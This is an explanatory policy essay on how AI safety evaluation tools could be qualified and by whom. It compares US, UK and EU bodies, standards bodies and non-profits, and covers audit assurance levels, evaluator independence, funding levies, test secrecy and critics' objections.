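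The US government offers developers a voluntary 30-day review before release, and the executive order behind it rules out mandatory licensing. A draft House bill would have required twice-yearly audits of four leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

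Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a stronger federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI speeding up its own development, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The proposal is an early outline, not a bill, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Qualification would fit best under testing and auditing. Congress could require developers to use a qualified tool where one exists and to justify their choice of tool otherwise. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for a "qualified independent evaluator", but "qualified" there describes the evaluator, not the test.

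### Who could make the decision

| Body | Legal power | Access to models | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Can't compel developers to take part | Voluntary, for 30 days before release | Technical, but very few staff | Under pressure from the White House |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests by agreement with developers | Deep, but sometimes brief | Strong record in red-teaming | Publicly funded, but needs developers' goodwill |
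| EU AI Office | Can demand access and impose fines | By right | Can appoint outside experts | Separate from developers, but also the enforcer |
| Standards body with accredited laboratories | None, unless a law adopts its standards | By contract | Strong on procedure, weaker on new risks | Companies help write the standards and pay the laboratories |
| Independent non-profit | None | By agreement | Strong, but with few people | Depends on its funding |
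| The developer itself | Controls its own releases | Complete | Knows the model best | None |

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. According to Mills, it can require a developer to hand over source code and model weights, and a developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But if the office had relied on a tool to enforce the law, it might be reluctant to admit later that the tool was faulty. It could reduce this conflict of interest by having outside experts decide which tools qualify.

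The American centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Failing to publish would be a serious problem for a qualification body, because applicants learn from published decisions, such as the FDA's letters, how much evidence is enough.

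Britain's institute has shown that it can find weaknesses that others miss, but it doesn't control its timetable. Charnock and colleagues note that the institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such a short window would matter less for qualification than for testing a new release, because a body can validate a method over several months on models that are already public. It would mainly limit the local check.

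Standards bodies already know how to accredit laboratories by checking that their staff and procedures are competent. Accreditation would help establish what PCAST called validity as applied, but not foundational validity. The White House may also let the industry write the standards. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the White House's plan with six developers could include a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Such a body would have expertise and access, but its members would decide which tests could delay their own products.

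A non-profit could collect evidence from competing developers, as C-Path does from drug companies, but it couldn't make them provide any. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The model is the board that Congress created, after the energy company Enron collapsed, to oversee the auditors of American public companies. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts and collapsed too. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* uses the case to show how much an auditor can lose. But the threat to Arthur Andersen's reputation did not protect Enron's investors, who lost their money.

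The same structure could work for tools. The non-profit's technical staff would run the validation studies, a panel with no stake in the tools would decide on them, and a government would approve the rules and hear appeals. In the United States, binding developers to the result would require an act of Congress. The EU could start sooner because the AI Office already has the power to obtain access.

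### A scheme inside one laboratory

A developer could start without waiting for a government. It would first register every tool that can influence a release, with its context of use and its stage of recognition. A validation team would review the evidence. The team should not build the tools or report to the managers responsible for launching products, and its head should be able to go directly to the company's board.

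For each release, the developer would then list its safety claims, the tool used to support each claim and the tool's status. The main rule would be that a result from a tool without the required status can count against a release but not in favour of it.

Suppose the developer wants to launch a model in six weeks, and the model gets a low score on a biology benchmark that has reached only stage 2. Under the rule, the score can't replace an uplift trial, and there is no time to run one. The developer can delay the launch, or it can assume that the model could help someone make a pathogen and rely on safeguards. The second option requires the red-teaming protocol to be qualified for showing that the safeguards will hold. If the protocol isn't qualified for that, the developer could start with a small group of vetted customers.

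Executives will sometimes want to override the rule. The scheme could allow this if a named executive signs a statement of the reasons, the board sees it before the launch, and the model's public safety report discloses the override. Outsiders could then see how often overrides happened.

The developer would still be judging its own work. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by repeating some of the validation studies, chosen at random after the validation team has finished. If two of ten studies had a serious error, repeating two would catch at least one faulty study 38% of the time, and repeating four, 67% of the time.

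### Approving audits and evaluators instead

Two proposals from 2026 would make AI testing more trustworthy without approving any tools. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit of a whole company.

| Level | Typical duration | What auditors can examine | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal information | Possible now |
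| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Some model internals, internal documents, and staff in several departments | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full model internals and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance, with the aim of detecting deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

A high level of assurance doesn't mean the company's tests are valid. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to check that it ran them as described. If a benchmark poorly predicts real-world harm, the auditors will get the same misleading score. Conversely, a qualified tool can give a correct result on a public model while the company runs a more dangerous one internally. Brundage and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake, which audits would cover and qualification would not. Several contributors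 to their paper work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would gain work if audits became common.

The second proposal concerns the people who do the testing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

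1. No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or makes payment depend on its findings.
2. Companies bring in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods and findings, with time-limited redactions for a few reasons such as security.
4. Companies can't retaliate with lawsuits, and the evaluators' funding survives unflattering results.
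5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data.

These conditions matter even for a well-validated tool. Suppose an evaluator using a qualified red-teaming protocol has a 60% chance of finding a particular weakness in a model. A developer that quietly hired five evaluators would have a 92% chance of getting at least one report that missed the weakness, if their results were independent. If the developer published only that report, it would mislead readers even though the evaluator had followed the protocol correctly. A qualification body should therefore require developers to register each test before it begins and to disclose every result.

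Evaluators also change jobs, and Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves between auditors and AI companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined a California state agency, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't imply wrongdoing. But the field is small, so a strict waiting period could exclude many of the people who understand the tests.

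### Who would pay

AI developers would have the same reason as drug companies to let somebody else pay for validation. Suppose a study costs $3 million, close to METR's estimate for one biology benchmark, and would save each of six developers $1 million of its own work. Together they would save $6 million, but none would spend $3 million to save $1 million. If they split the cost, each would pay $500,000 and gain $500,000 overall. But a developer that refused to join could save $1 million without paying anything, while the other five paid $600,000 each. If several refused, nobody would run the study.

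A compulsory levy would solve that problem. The amounts are small for the companies concerned. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's framework would apply to companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A $3 million study is 0.3% of a $1 billion research budget. As with uplift trials, finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money.

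Payment also affects independence. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of computing tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so there is no sign that the credits softened them. But an evaluator with no other source of credits could not investigate a company that refused to provide them.

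The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now produce the evaluations themselves or select the vendors who do. If the clearinghouse collected the levy and assigned the evaluators, a developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work. Developers might still lobby for a lower levy after an unwelcome result, so the law should fix the amount for several years at a time.

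### Keeping a test secret without hiding its faults

Keeping questions secret protects a test from contamination, but secrecy is hard to maintain because evaluators usually send the questions to the servers of the developer, which has the strongest reason to want them. The developer could promise not to keep the questions, or it could give the model to a public body to run, as NIST plans to do in its AITE programme.

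A large bank of questions would help only for a while. If evaluators draw 100 questions at random from a bank of 1,000 for each test, a developer that saves them will have about 41% of the bank after five tests. The qualification body would therefore have to keep writing new questions.

Most of the other material can be public, including the context of use, the validation protocol, the error rates and the reasons for the decision. The body could also publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden questions, so that when it later releases them, anyone could confirm that it had not changed them after seeing the results. Some material may have to stay hidden permanently, because an accurate answer about making a pathogen will still be dangerous in ten years. Permanent secrecy conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's demand for time-limited redactions, but an exception for such answers seems reasonable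 if outside experts can inspect them.

Evaluators also learn the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and secure rooms for reading documents. Each precaution takes time, which is already short before a release.

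### The objections

Critics have raised the following objections to audits, certified verifiers and AI legislation in general, but all of them apply to qualifying tools.

The FDA's record supports the complaint that qualification is too slow. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Local checks on each release would address much of this, but they don't help with a new type of model that no qualified tool covers. Amodei's proposal includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That would be long enough for a local check, but hardly for an eight-week laboratory trial and its analysis.

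The Carnegie report warns that acting early on a fast-changing technology can lock in weak methods and ineffective policies, but that acting late can leave society exposed. Expiry dates don't guarantee that the body will reject an outdated test, because developers will have built their procedures around it and many will want to keep it. The body could counter this by letting developers use newer, unqualified tools alongside qualified ones and publishing any case in which a newer tool finds something the qualified one missed.

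*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An early version of SB 813 might have protected companies more directly, by letting certification shield developers from liability in lawsuits over their certified models, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

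Qualifying a tool need not create such a shield, because the decision is about the tool, not the model. A law could state that a clear result from a qualified tool is evidence a court may consider but creates no presumption that the developer was careful. Developers would still cite the result in their defence, and a jury might give it too much weight. The list of excluded uses would help plaintiffs, since a developer that had used the tool outside its context of use would find it harder to claim it had acted responsibly.

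David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Karpf (2026), writing from a different political direction, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Both worry that leading companies could write rules that suit them. In qualifying tests, the risk is that the largest developers would supply most of the evidence, so the tests would work best on their models.

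Shared tools could also help smaller companies, which would not have to pay for their own validation studies. The effect on competition depends on what each company must still do itself. If a local check cost $200,000, a leading developer could easily pay, but a start-up might drop a product. The levy could pay for small companies' checks, and the body could require validation on models from several developers, including small ones. Separately, BSA considers California's scheme premature and fears that states will set conflicting rules. The industry is divided, since OpenAI supported both California laws.

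The hardest objection to answer is that official recognition would lend authority to immature science. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build. Government endorsement of a qualified test could persuade people to accept a safety claim they would have doubted from the developer alone, even if the evidence were no better.

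The usual reply is that developers already rely on these tests, and a formal process would at least expose the weak ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should judge AI's high-stakes outputs by verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions. But a qualification body would also be an institution asking for trust, and it would deserve that trust only if it were willing to refuse to qualify some tools. It would face pressure to approve something, because it would look like a failure if it spent years and several million dollars without qualifying any tools. Its funding should therefore not depend on how many tools it approves, and it should publish refusals in as much detail as approvals.
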